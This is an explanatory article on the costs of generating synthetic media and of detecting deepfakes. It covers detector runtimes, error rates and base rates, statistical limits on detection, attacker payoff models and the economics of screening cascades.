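# The Cost of Making Synthetic Media and the Cost of Detecting It

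## What fakes, detectors and their costs are

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that a generative AI model has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person, such as a video with one man's face on another's body, lips redrawn to fit a new soundtrack, or a cloned voice on the telephone. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a deepfake as media that AI materially helped to make and that is plausible enough to give an audience a credible false impression of who did what, when or where.

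Much synthetic media deceives nobody. An advertiser can generate a whole commercial and label it accurately, and a genuine performance can include synthetic speech. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore treats a finding that an item is synthetic as the start of an investigation. Someone still has to decide whether the item does harm, which also costs money. Below, "attacker" means anyone who uses synthetic media to deceive, and "defender" means anyone who tries to stop the deception, such as a bank or a video platform.

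### How a generator makes an image or a video

A generator is an AI model that produces synthetic media. For images and video, it is now usually a diffusion model. To train one, engineers gradually add random noise to real pictures until only noise is left, and teach a neural network to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little more noise each time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the picture as emerging from coarse to fine. Each step requires a full pass through a large network, and *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) reports that these passes account for most of the computation needed to produce a sample.

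Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models*, break the running time into parts. Leaving out a term for data transfer and coordination, their account comes to this:

time per sample ≈ time to encode the prompt + (*K* × time per network evaluation) + time to decode the result

Here *K* is the number of network evaluations, which can exceed the number of steps. Guidance, a technique that pushes the picture towards the prompt, can require two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, so 30 steps become 60 evaluations. Video increases the other factor, the time per evaluation. Many of these networks cut their input into small pieces called tokens and compare every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. A clip with ten times as many tokens as a still image needs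 a hundred times as many comparisons, although the computation in other parts of the network grows more slowly.

A standard diffusion model makes dozens of passes, but engineers can also reduce *K* through distillation, in which they train a second model to reproduce the slow one's output in far fewer steps. Lai and colleagues put the number at "often only a few or even one". Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, typically produce a sample in a single pass, and *Higher-order Diffusion Sampling via Chebyshev Interpolation and Gauss--Seidel Iterations* (2026) contrasts them with diffusion models to explain why diffusion is slow.

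### How a detector checks a file

A detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of media is to be synthetic. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled examples of authentic and synthetic files. To check an image, the detector shrinks it to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, runs it through the network once and returns a single number. Checking a fake takes less computing than making one, in large part because the detector doesn't repeat this process or build a high-resolution picture.

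Some detectors need no training on fakes. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, add faint, fine-grained noise to an image and measure how much it changes an existing vision network's internal description of the image. The description tends to change more for authentic photographs, which have more varied fine detail, than for generated images. They count this as one pass of the network, though comparing the two versions requires a description of each, which could mean two passes. On one A100, a data-center AI chip, their program processed 59,658 images in 437 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds each. *RA-Det* (2026) reports 16 to 25 milliseconds for three other detectors.

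Reconstruction detectors are an exception and can take much longer to run. They assume that a generator can reproduce a generated image more faithfully than it can a camera photograph, so they run part or all of a generator and measure the error. One of them, ZeroFake, took about 35 seconds per image in Sonoda and Srinivasan's comparison, about 4,800 times as long as their own method on the same chip. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports between 0.75 and 2.46 seconds for three more. The time depends on how much of the generator the detector runs. The video detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) encodes and decodes the clip through the generator's compression stage and takes only 0.117 seconds per video.

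### Errors, thresholds and base rates

A score becomes a decision only when the defender picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are fake, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Authentic | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All items | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are fake, here 10%. A third of the flagged items are authentic even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because authentic items outnumber fakes nine to one. That share rises as fakes become rarer. For one combination of detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the share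 of flagged items that are fake drops from 94% when half of all items are fake to 1.4% when one in 1,000 is.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic items. The right setting depends on which mistake has worse consequences. Google's *Classification*, a course page on evaluating models, recommends accepting a lower true positive rate when false alarms have very serious consequences, and a higher false positive rate when misses do.

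The data used to set a detector's threshold matter as much as the detector, so a false positive rate is close to meaningless without the origin of its threshold. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors, eleven published methods and their own variant of a published method, on real smartphone photographs, so every flag was a false alarm. They set each threshold at the point where false alarms and misses were equally frequent on a reference set of real and fake images. A detector named UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the photographs when the reference set used older GAN images, and 39.1%, with the same weights, when it used modern AI images.

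Researchers use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random authentic item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table above covers only one threshold, so it is not enough to calculate an AUC. A defender also cannot work out from an AUC alone how many users a deployed detector will wrongly block. Sonoda and Srinivasan report an average AUC of 0.881 on their hardest set of images and leave the choice of a threshold to future work, so a company that adopted their method would have to choose its own threshold before it could estimate the cost of false alarms.

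### Who pays for what

The attacker first needs a tool, which may be a paid service or a free model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that face animation from a single example and real-time voice cloning now run on consumer hardware. The attacker also pays for computing on every attempt, including failed ones. If one attempt in five looks right, a usable fake takes an average of five generations, plus the time to review them. Skill used to be a large expense because a convincing forgery required a video editor or a voice actor. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that prompts, templates and turnkey services have largely replaced that skill, and that attackers can retry until the output looks right for its audience.

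The cost of a fake includes delivery, which is easy to overlook. The maker gains nothing until the fake reaches someone who acts on it. That takes accounts or phone numbers, some knowledge of the target, often a person to keep up the conversation, and, in a fraud, a way to collect the money. Generative models help with parts of this work, but it still costs money.

The defender's costs start with training the detector, which includes collecting or generating example fakes. Each check then uses computing power. People review some or all of what the detector flags, and they spend time on authentic items as well as fakes. When the system blocks an authentic item, a customer cannot make a payment or a user loses a post, and some of them complain or leave. The last cost is retraining. Gazis and colleagues describe detection as a moving target, because a detector trained on the traces of today's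 generators may fail once attackers suppress or replace those traces.

Building a system has a fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how much the system is used, while each additional fake or check has a marginal cost. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) improves a detector by generating 20,000 training images close to the boundary between "real" and "fake". This takes about 25 GPU-hours once, or 90,000 GPU-seconds (a GPU-second is one second of work by one AI chip), and adds nothing to the time of a later check. Spread over 1,000 checks, it adds 90 GPU-seconds to each, far more than the check itself takes. Over 100 million checks, it adds less than a thousandth of a GPU-second to each. A small firm and a large platform could therefore run the same detector at very different average costs. The fixed cost recurs whenever a new generator forces a retraining, so the average cost depends on the number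 of checks between retrainings.

Attackers also have fixed costs, such as learning the tool, setting up accounts and building a model of the target's voice. Once that is done, another call with the same voice costs little.

Computing and money should be counted separately. The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Cutting FLOPs does not cut running time by the same proportion. By Gao and colleagues' formula, if a share *p* of the original running time is unchanged and the rest becomes *r* times faster, the whole becomes 1/[*p* + (1 − *p*)/*r*] times faster. If a fifth of the time is unchanged and the rest becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. GPU-seconds can be converted into money at the chip's rental price, which varies by chip. Comparing only the computing used to make and detect fakes leaves out reviewers' time and lost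 customers, which can be measured in money but not in GPU-seconds.

### Phones and platforms

Defenders work in two different settings. One is the edge device, a phone, browser or other user device that runs the detector itself. It checks a few items, such as the face in a video meeting or the voice behind a payment request, and has to answer during the call with limited memory and power. *DefakeQ* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses these limits with quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster. Quantization harms detectors more than most networks because the traces of forgery are faint and unevenly spread through the layers, and coarse rounding can erase them. *DefakeQ* therefore keeps more bits in the layers that matter most. It shrinks detectors to between 10% and 20% of their original size while retaining up to 90% of their original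 accuracy, though the loss still matters when a payment depends on the answer.

The other setting is the platform that checks every upload. It has data-center chips and can run networks too large for a phone, but the volume of uploads is a problem. Almost all of them may be authentic, and with ten million authentic uploads a day, a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Volume also limits how much computation the platform can use on each check. Gazis and colleagues observe that detectors that examine single frames suit large-scale screening because they need little computation, but that they can miss a forgery whose flaws show only in the motion between frames.

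The settings also differ in who bears the burden. Running a detector on a phone drains the owner's battery and causes delay, but nobody pays for rented computing. A platform pays for the chips and the reviewers, while users whose posts it wrongly blocks bear part of the harm from its mistakes.

### The popular claim and three questions

Writers on synthetic media often say that it is cheap to make and expensive to detect. Gazis and colleagues remark in passing that "it is cheaper to generate than to thoroughly authenticate". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* goes further: "Generation cost approaches zero while detection remains unreliable", which it calls a fundamental asymmetry between offense and defense. Michael Barr, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a related argument to bankers in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (2025). He argued that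 fraudsters can try many approaches on many victims at low marginal cost and need only a few successes, whereas banks must test their defenses carefully, move more slowly and pay heavily for a single failure.

These statements make different claims. Thorough authentication may take hours of a specialist's work, which certainly costs more than a prompt. Unreliability refers to a detector's error rate, which can be high at any price. Barr compares what the two sides have at stake. The evidence is also mixed. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports on a team that entered both sides of an audio competition and found that the defender had the advantage. Its detector caught every fake that participants had generated and scored 0.95, while its generator, the best in the contest at evasion, scored 0.43. The two scores come from different tasks, so the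 gap between them means little, but a detector that caught all the contestants' fakes is hard to reconcile with a fundamental advantage for the forger.

The claim can be tested once it is split into three parts. One part compares the marginal cost of making a fake with the marginal cost of checking an item. For computing costs, this comparison can be settled by timing both tasks on a known chip.

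The cost per fake caught is the defender's total cost divided by the number of fakes the system stops. In the table of 1,000 items, the detector catches 90 fakes, so the cost of each catch includes about eleven checks, one and a half reviews if people look at everything flagged, half a wrongly flagged authentic item, and a share of training and retraining. This figure could be large even if the computing for a single check costs very little.

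The last part is the profit per attack, which is the chance that an attack succeeds times what it brings in, minus the cost of making and delivering it. Detection lowers the chance of success, but a bank clerk can also lower it without examining the audio, by hanging up and calling the customer back on a known number.

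## Theory: the statistical limits of detection

The cost per fake caught and the profit per attack both depend on how often a detector is right. More computing can improve a poor detector, but only up to a limit that depends on how much authentic and synthetic files differ.

### Total variation distance

Imagine a list of every possible file of one type, such as every ten-second voice recording. Real speakers produce each recording on the list with some probability *P*, and a generator produces it with some probability *Q*. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is

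TV = ½ × the sum of |*P* − *Q*| over all files on the list

It is 0 if both sources produce every file equally often, and 1 if no file could come from both. Suppose, unrealistically, that recordings came in only three kinds:

| | Clear | Muffled | Metallic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speakers | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Generator | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. A detector that flags the metallic recordings has a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 20%. Those rates are 0.2 apart, and no other rule can pull them further apart. In general, whichever files a detector flags,

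true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The inequality holds however much computing a detector uses. If a person and a generator could both have produced a file, no analysis of the file alone can establish which of them did. Schnell (2026) writes in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, that the overlap "belongs to the statistical experiment, not to the ingenuity of the classifier". With equal numbers of authentic and synthetic files, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), or 40% in the example.

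Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the inequality into a limit on the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof was written for text but works for any two distributions, including those of images or voices. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUC, cannot rise above the line "false positive rate + TV" or above 1. The area under that limit is the right-hand side of the formula. For TV = 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

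This is a ceiling, and the best detector may fall short of it. In the example of three kinds of recording, the best possible AUC is 0.63. The other limits follow directly from the inequality:

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
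| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The third column matters most to a platform or a bank. At a TV of 0.5, the AUC can reach 0.875, but a defender limited to a 1% false positive rate will still miss about half of the fakes at best. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Treating authentic media as one distribution also hides the possibility that some people's voices, cameras or telephone lines produce recordings that closely resemble synthetic ones. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works out the consequence for student essays, and the same arithmetic applies to a bank's callers. Suppose that for a tenth of customers the TV between their calls and synthetic speech is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of fakes must flag at least 75% of those customers' genuine calls, which is 7.5% of all genuine calls even if it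 never flags anyone else. A better detector would not help these customers, because the overlap is in the recordings. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them for voices.

### Several samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender often has more than one sample to judge. One toss provides little evidence that a coin is slightly loaded, but a few thousand tosses make it clear.

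A detector that is nearly useless on one recording can be reliable on a batch of independent recordings from the same source. With 230 such recordings, the detector that flags 20% of real recordings and 40% of synthetic ones should flag about 46 if the source is a real speaker and about 92 if it is a generator. The defender sets the threshold halfway between, at 69. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that the count falls on the wrong side is at most e^(−*n*·TV²/2) for *n* samples, which here is about 1% in either direction.

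The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV². For the same 1% error, this calculation gives about 920 samples at a TV of 0.1 and 23,000 at 0.02. Some number of samples is enough whenever TV is above zero. Computing is a minor obstacle because Sonoda and Srinivasan's detector takes 7 milliseconds per image, so 230 checks take less than two seconds. However, enough samples must exist and arrive before the harm is done.

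Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because combining two independent scores of equal quality would give about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves. Something besides the second passage probably contributed, perhaps the way they built the training pairs. In their tests with longer passages, AUCs for ready-made detectors also rose with passage length, from around 0.5 to 0.9.

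The calculation requires independent samples. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a second of footage at 24 frames per second contains far fewer than 24 useful samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to samples that partly repeat earlier ones, and found that detection needs more samples as the repetition gets stronger.

The defender's best case is an account with years of posts, such as the suspected bot account used as an example for the many-samples result. But the posts must all come from the same source. If the owner has uploaded 200 genuine photographs and one fake, the history contains only one sample of the fake. A long telephone call offers hundreds of short stretches of speech, but they are not independent because they share a voice, a microphone and a line, and the caller may ask for the money in the first minute. A new account with one image, or a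 single voicemail, gives the defender one sample. A student's essay is also one sample, and Garland points out that in such a case the many-samples result guarantees nothing useful when the total variation distance (TV) is small.

A defender with one weak sample can look for a different kind of evidence. Schnell compares a detector, which must judge a finished text, with an examiner, who can choose each question based on the last answer. Good questions raise the TV between a person's replies and a machine's. A watermark, a hidden signal that a generator places in its output, raises TV by changing *Q*. Signed provenance, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, gives the defender something to check besides the content. The inequality still holds in each case, but TV is larger.

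### Chance performance at equilibrium

The most pessimistic argument about detection comes from game theory. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, drew on his earlier work on GANs, in which a generator and a detector train against each other. If the generator produces some kind of file more often than it occurs in the real world, the detector can gain by flagging it, and the generator can then gain by producing it less often. This continues until *Q* equals *P* for every file. TV is then zero, and the detector does no better than chance. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

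Goodfellow qualified his claim with "given enough computation and enough data". He also wrote that detectors can still work in the short term, while generators and detectors are approaching the equilibrium. His argument does not show when they would reach it. He added that signing authentic media may prove more useful in the long run than detecting fakes.

Real generators also may not be heading toward the equilibrium. In the game, the generator's only objective is to match authentic data. A company that sells an image generator wants pictures that its customers like, and few customers care whether the sensor noise is right. A fraudster wants a voice that convinces one accountant. Either can succeed with a TV close to 1, since a person may not notice differences that a program detects easily. The equilibrium becomes more relevant if detectors start blocking many fakes, because attackers then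 have a reason to pay for generators that remove the remaining traces.

### One success is enough

Goodfellow's second argument applies long before any equilibrium is reached. A detector can be right 99% of the time on a test collection and still fail in use, because someone who wants to spread a damaging image needs only one version that passes. He adds that passing the detector makes the image more credible than it would be if no detector existed.

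If a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. With a true positive rate of 99.9%, the chance that at least one passes is still about 10%, and reducing it to 1% requires a true positive rate of 99.99%. If attempts are free and unlimited, one will eventually pass unless the true positive rate is 100%.

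Limiting the number of attempts is a cheaper way to reduce the attacker's chance of success than improving the detector. If the defender locks the attacker out after three attempts, that chance falls from 63% to 3% with the same detector. Goodfellow makes a similar point about a guarded building where a camera checks faces at the door. An intruder who fails may be arrested, so he has little chance to experiment, and a low error rate is a real deterrent. An anonymous uploader, by contrast, risks nothing by failing. The limit also has to cover all the attacker's attempts, which is impossible if anyone can get a copy of the detector and experiment in private.

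The figure of 63% also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which they rarely are. Correlated errors make a breach less likely but let many more fakes through when one happens. Suppose a detector always catches fakes from 99 generators and always misses those from one other, and an attacker picks one of the 100 generators at random for all 100 tries. The average true positive rate is still 99%, but the chance that any fake passes is now 1%. If the attacker picks the generator that the detector misses, all 100 fakes pass.

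In the extreme case, an attacker reuses a single file, because a detector that passes a file once will pass identical copies every time unless the detector changes. Goodfellow illustrates this with an ordinary image classifier that errs on 2% of inputs. An adversary with 10,000 attempts needs about 50 to find a mistake and can repeat it for the other 9,950, which raises the error rate to 99.5%. He recommends research on models that keep changing after deployment. A platform can also keep a record of known fakes and block further copies, but someone must first recognize that the original is fake.

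The one-success argument and the many-samples reply describe the same series of uploads. If the defender can link 100 tries to one person, they are 100 samples from one source, and nearly all of them set off the detector. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an authentic user's first three uploads would all be flagged only one time in a million. The true figure is higher because errors on authentic files also cluster, for instance around an unusual camera. If the attacker can use a new identity for each try, the defender sees 100 apparently unrelated people with one file each. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the price of a new account or telephone number, which has nothing to do with the detector.

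### "The unwinnable arms race"

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, tried to find out when detectors are at the greatest disadvantage. They took 19 sets of images, ranging from handwritten digits to medical scans and photographs of food, and reduced them all to 32 by 32 pixels. For each set they trained a diffusion model to imitate the images and six detectors to tell its output from the originals. Their measure of complexity was how poorly a set compresses: the compressed size divided by the original size. Half of the test images were fake, so guessing would score 50%. Grouped by complexity, their results are these:

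| Compressed size / original size | Image sets | Average accuracy of the six detectors | Accuracy of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16–0.40 | 4 | 76–82% | 94–99% |
| 0.50–0.63 | 7 | 91–99% | 99.8–100% |
| 0.68–0.75 | 8 | 80–91% | 97–100% |

The averages are highest in the middle. Aczel and colleagues explain that the generator learns simple images almost perfectly, while very varied images hide its mistakes. The last column supports only the first half of this explanation. The best detector was ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million adjustable numbers, which they retrained in full for each image set. It scored 99.9% on the food photographs, while the smallest detector, with about 40,000 adjustable numbers, scored 57.7%. The generator's mistakes were therefore detectable, but the small network lacked the capacity to find them. More computing power removes this limit.

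They tested resolution on one set of medical images, at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. Detection improved as the images grew, and at 128 pixels every detector was highly accurate, because the generator reproduced fine detail less faithfully. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people judged video clips more accurately at higher resolution, but most automated detectors did not. The two findings are compatible. A sharper file contains everything in the blurred version and more, so the best possible detector cannot do worse on it, but a particular detector may not use the extra detail, especially if it first shrinks every image to a fixed size.

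The word "unwinnable" comes from a short proof that when *Q* equals *P*, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. The proof is correct, but it again covers only the case TV = 0, and none of the 19 generators came close to that. The best detector's lowest score was 93.8%, on handwritten Japanese characters. Aczel and colleagues conclude that the battle will probably be lost eventually, but acknowledge that they studied it at one point in time and not how it develops. Their measurements don't support the title. They also don't show that defenders are winning in practice, because each detector had trained on thousands of images from the same generator it was tested on, and the generators were small.

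### Undetectable in the limit and undetectable now

Applying the equilibrium to present-day fakes requires showing that TV is already small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, but acknowledge that this is hard to verify. In one of their two experiments, larger networks imitated artificial three-word sequences more closely than smaller ones did. In the other, the estimated TV between web text and the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell as the model grew. To make that estimate possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards most of the information in the text and can only lower TV, so the result suggests a trend without showing how close the full texts were.

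Measuring TV directly is impractical for images or speech, but a detector's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. As Garland notes, if a classifier is right with probability *a* on equal numbers of real and fake files, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. The 93.8% accuracy on Japanese characters therefore implies a TV of at least about 0.88. A score of 50% does not prove that TV is small, because the classifier may be a bad one.

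Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, looked for the point at which detection becomes impossible. They shrank, blurred, cropped or compressed real and generated images in the same way, and trained new classifiers for each kind of damage. The classifiers told faces from a latent diffusion model apart from photographs with 99.5% accuracy at 64 by 64 pixels and 73.7% at 16 by 16, where a person can hardly make out a face. The 73.7% figure implies a TV of at least 0.47 between the thumbnails, and the TV between the full images is at least as large because shrinking only removes information. Classifiers given only the positions of 68 points on the face still reached 75% accuracy. Among general image generators, Midjourney came closest to real photographs, but the classifier reached 84.3% accuracy on its images even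 under the heaviest compression tested. Accuracy fell to near chance only when the damage had removed almost all of the picture.

The claim "undetectable now" is therefore false for these generators. However, most of them date from 2020 to 2023, and the floor does not cover newer ones. The classifiers also had tens of thousands of examples from the generator they were detecting, which a defender facing an unfamiliar generator would not have. They could also exploit any consistent difference in how the researchers had prepared the two collections.

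When a working detector starts missing the output of a new generator, the misses alone don't show whether the best achievable accuracy has dropped or the detector needs updating. A practical test is to retrain it on examples from that generator. If accuracy recovers, the output still differs detectably from real media, and fresh data and larger networks are worth the money. If several strong, well-trained classifiers stay near chance, more computing is unlikely to help, and the defender would do better to pay for other evidence, such as a longer history, a signed file or a call back to a known number.

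## Theory: when faking pays and what screening costs

A detector that misses some fakes can still stop an attacker who is after money, as long as the average attempt costs more than it brings in. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, express the attacker's expected payoff from one attempt as

payoff = (1 − *p*)·*r* − *p*·*c_f* − *c_i*

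Here *p* is the probability of detection, *r* is the reward for success, *c_f* is the cost of failure, such as a lost account or an arrest, and *c_i* is the cost of the attack itself. The payoff is negative, and a rational attacker gives up, when

*p* > (*r* − *c_i*) / (*r* + *c_f*)

Suppose a fake costs $50 to make and deliver, a fake that passes the detector brings in $10,000, and failure costs nothing. The defender then has to detect 99.5% of attempts to make them unprofitable. That describes a well-researched attack on one accountant who is likely to pay. In a mass campaign where only one target in 100 pays, the average reward for getting past the detector is $100, and a detection rate of 50% is enough. A cost of failure also lowers the threshold:

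| Average reward | Cost of failure | Detection rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 99.5% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 49.8% |
| $100 | $0 | 50% |
| $100 | $1,000 | 4.5% |

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derive the same condition in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* and conclude that in practice an attacker will attack whenever there is even a slight chance of success. They assume that punishment is rare and that the reward is much larger than the running costs. Both assumptions fit the top row of the table, but the second fails for the mass campaign, where each attempt costs half of what it is expected to earn.

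The *p* in the formula is the detection rate for the method the attacker picks, which may be far below the detector's average. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar argue that attackers learn which method gets through by trial and error and from each other. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of fakes from nine tools and 40% from a tenth. Its average is 94%, and at that rate the mass campaign would lose $44 per attempt. If the campaign uses only the tenth tool, it makes $10 per attempt. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar therefore advise defenders to raise the lowest detection rate instead of the average. For tools the defender has never seen, they suggest leaving each known tool out of training in turn and using the worst result as a rough estimate of the detection rate.

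This analysis requires a value for *r*. Someone who makes a fake to humiliate a classmate or sway an election isn't measuring the payoff in dollars, so the formula can't give a detection rate that would deter them.

### The defender's bill

The attacker pays for fakes, while the defender pays to check everything. For *N* items, the defender's total cost is

*F* + *N* × [*d* + *h* × (*b* × true positive rate + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)]

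where *F* is the fixed cost of building and retraining the detector, *d* is the cost of one check, *h* is the cost of one human review and *b* is the base rate. The part in round brackets is the share of all items that the detector flags.

Consider only the computing for now. The defender spends *N* × *d* on checks. If each fake takes *g* to generate, the attackers together spend *b* × *N* × *g*. The defender therefore computes more than the attackers whenever

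*b* < *d*/*g*

The break-even base rate is the share of uploads that must be fake for checking every upload to take as much computing as making the fakes. It equals the computing needed for one check divided by the computing needed for one fake. Sonoda and Srinivasan's detector takes 7 milliseconds per image. Suppose a generator takes 2 seconds per image on the same chip, which gives a break-even rate of 0.35%. If 0.1% of a million uploads are fake, checking them all takes 7,000 GPU-seconds, while making the 1,000 fakes took 2,000. The defender uses 3.5 times as much computing as the attackers, even though one check takes less than a hundredth of the computing needed to make one fake.

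The result depends on how attackers work. If they discard four of every five images, each usable fake takes 10 seconds, the break-even base rate drops to 0.07%, and the attackers become the side that uses more compute. The costs are small in either case. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the chip, the 7,000 GPU-seconds cost about $4.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. For the same million uploads, it produces these results:

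| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Authentic | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All uploads | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flags are correct. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged item and earns $20 an hour, the reviews take 363 hours and cost $7,260. A platform that receives a million uploads a day would need 45 people working eight-hour shifts. Their wages are nearly 1,900 times the computing bill. Each fake caught costs about $8.07, of which computing is less than half a cent. These figures leave out the fixed cost and any harm to the users whose 9,990 authentic uploads were flagged.

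Reducing the false positive rate saves far more than raising the true positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags 1,899 items, 47% of them correctly, and the review bill falls to $1,266. If the true positive rate rose to 100% instead, the platform would catch another 100 fakes, but only 9% of flags would be correct.

This problem arose in computer security long before deepfakes. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a program that catches every intrusion can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. He worried less about the cost of investigating false alarms than about the risk that the person in charge would learn to ignore alarms.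 He noted that burglars do better to tackle an ordinary alarm system in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms.

Because computing is cheap, one possible remedy is a detector that uses more of it per check, though this is not an option on phones. Aczel and colleagues point out that computing constraints limit the size of detectors in large-scale content moderation. In this example, a detector that used 100 times as much computing per check would add about $385 to the bill and would pay for itself if it removed 6% of the false alarms.

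Reviewing what the detector flags isn't always worth the cost. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models a firm that looks for intruders. The firm investigates an alarm only if doing so costs less than the damage it can expect to avert, which is the probability that the alarm is real, times the chance that the investigator recognizes an intrusion, times the damage that can still be undone. A two-minute review costs 67 cents, and 8% of flags are right. Even with perfect reviewers who can undo all the damage, reviewing flags pays only if the average fake does more than about $8 of harm. Only one in 9,900 of the uploads that the detector passed is fake, so reviewing a random one of those pays only if the average fake does at least $6,600 of harm.

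### Cascades

A cascade applies a cheap check to everything and a more expensive check only to what the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the expensive check costs *c*₂, and the cheap check flags a share *f* of all items, the average cost per item is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

The cascade can't catch a fake that the cheap first check clears, so its true positive rate is at most that of the first check. Designers therefore set the first check to err toward flagging. Early face-detection programs worked the same way. A first check that wrongly sent half of all non-faces on to the next check was still useful, because it almost never threw out a face.

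In this cascade, the detector above serves as the cheap check, and a slow reconstruction detector such as ZeroFake, which needs 35 seconds per image, follows it. Running the slow detector on all million uploads would cost about $19,400. Running it only on the 10,890 flagged items brings the total computing cost of both checks to $216. The example assumes that the slow detector confirms 95% of the flagged fakes and clears 95% of the flagged authentic items, and that reviewers then look at the remaining items. The last column shows the same cascade with a cheap check that flags more uploads (99% of fakes and 10% of authentic items).

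| | One detector | Cascade | Cascade with a lenient cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 900 | 855 | 940 |
| Authentic items sent to reviewers | 9,990 | 500 | 4,995 |
| Computing | $4 | $216 | $1,966 |
| Review | $7,260 | $903 | $3,957 |
| Cost per fake caught | $8.07 | $1.31 | $6.30 |

The cascade uses more than 50 times as much computing as the single detector but costs 85% less, because it replaces reviewers' time with machine time. It also misses 45 more fakes than the single detector does. The lenient version more than makes up that difference, catching about 85 more fakes than the ordinary cascade for an additional $4,800, or $56 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm an average fake does.

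The weak point of the calculation is the assumption that the slow detector clears 95% of the authentic items that the cheap one flagged. Heavily compressed photographs, or those from unusual cameras, may well confuse both detectors. The slow one would then clear fewer of the flagged items than its false positive rate on ordinary photographs suggests.

### One fake in many copies

An attacker can generate a file once and post it many times. If each fake appears in *m* uploads, the break-even base rate rises to *m* × *d*/*g*. With 100 copies of each fake, that rate rises from 0.35% to 35%, so the defender uses more compute than the attackers on almost any platform.

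*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) describes an extreme case outside audio and video, in which an attacker floods scientific conferences with generated papers. Generating one paper costs $2.33 and takes about 20 minutes, with a 94% success rate. The attacker can submit it to one conference after another for almost nothing, while volunteer reviewers spend thousands of hours reading.

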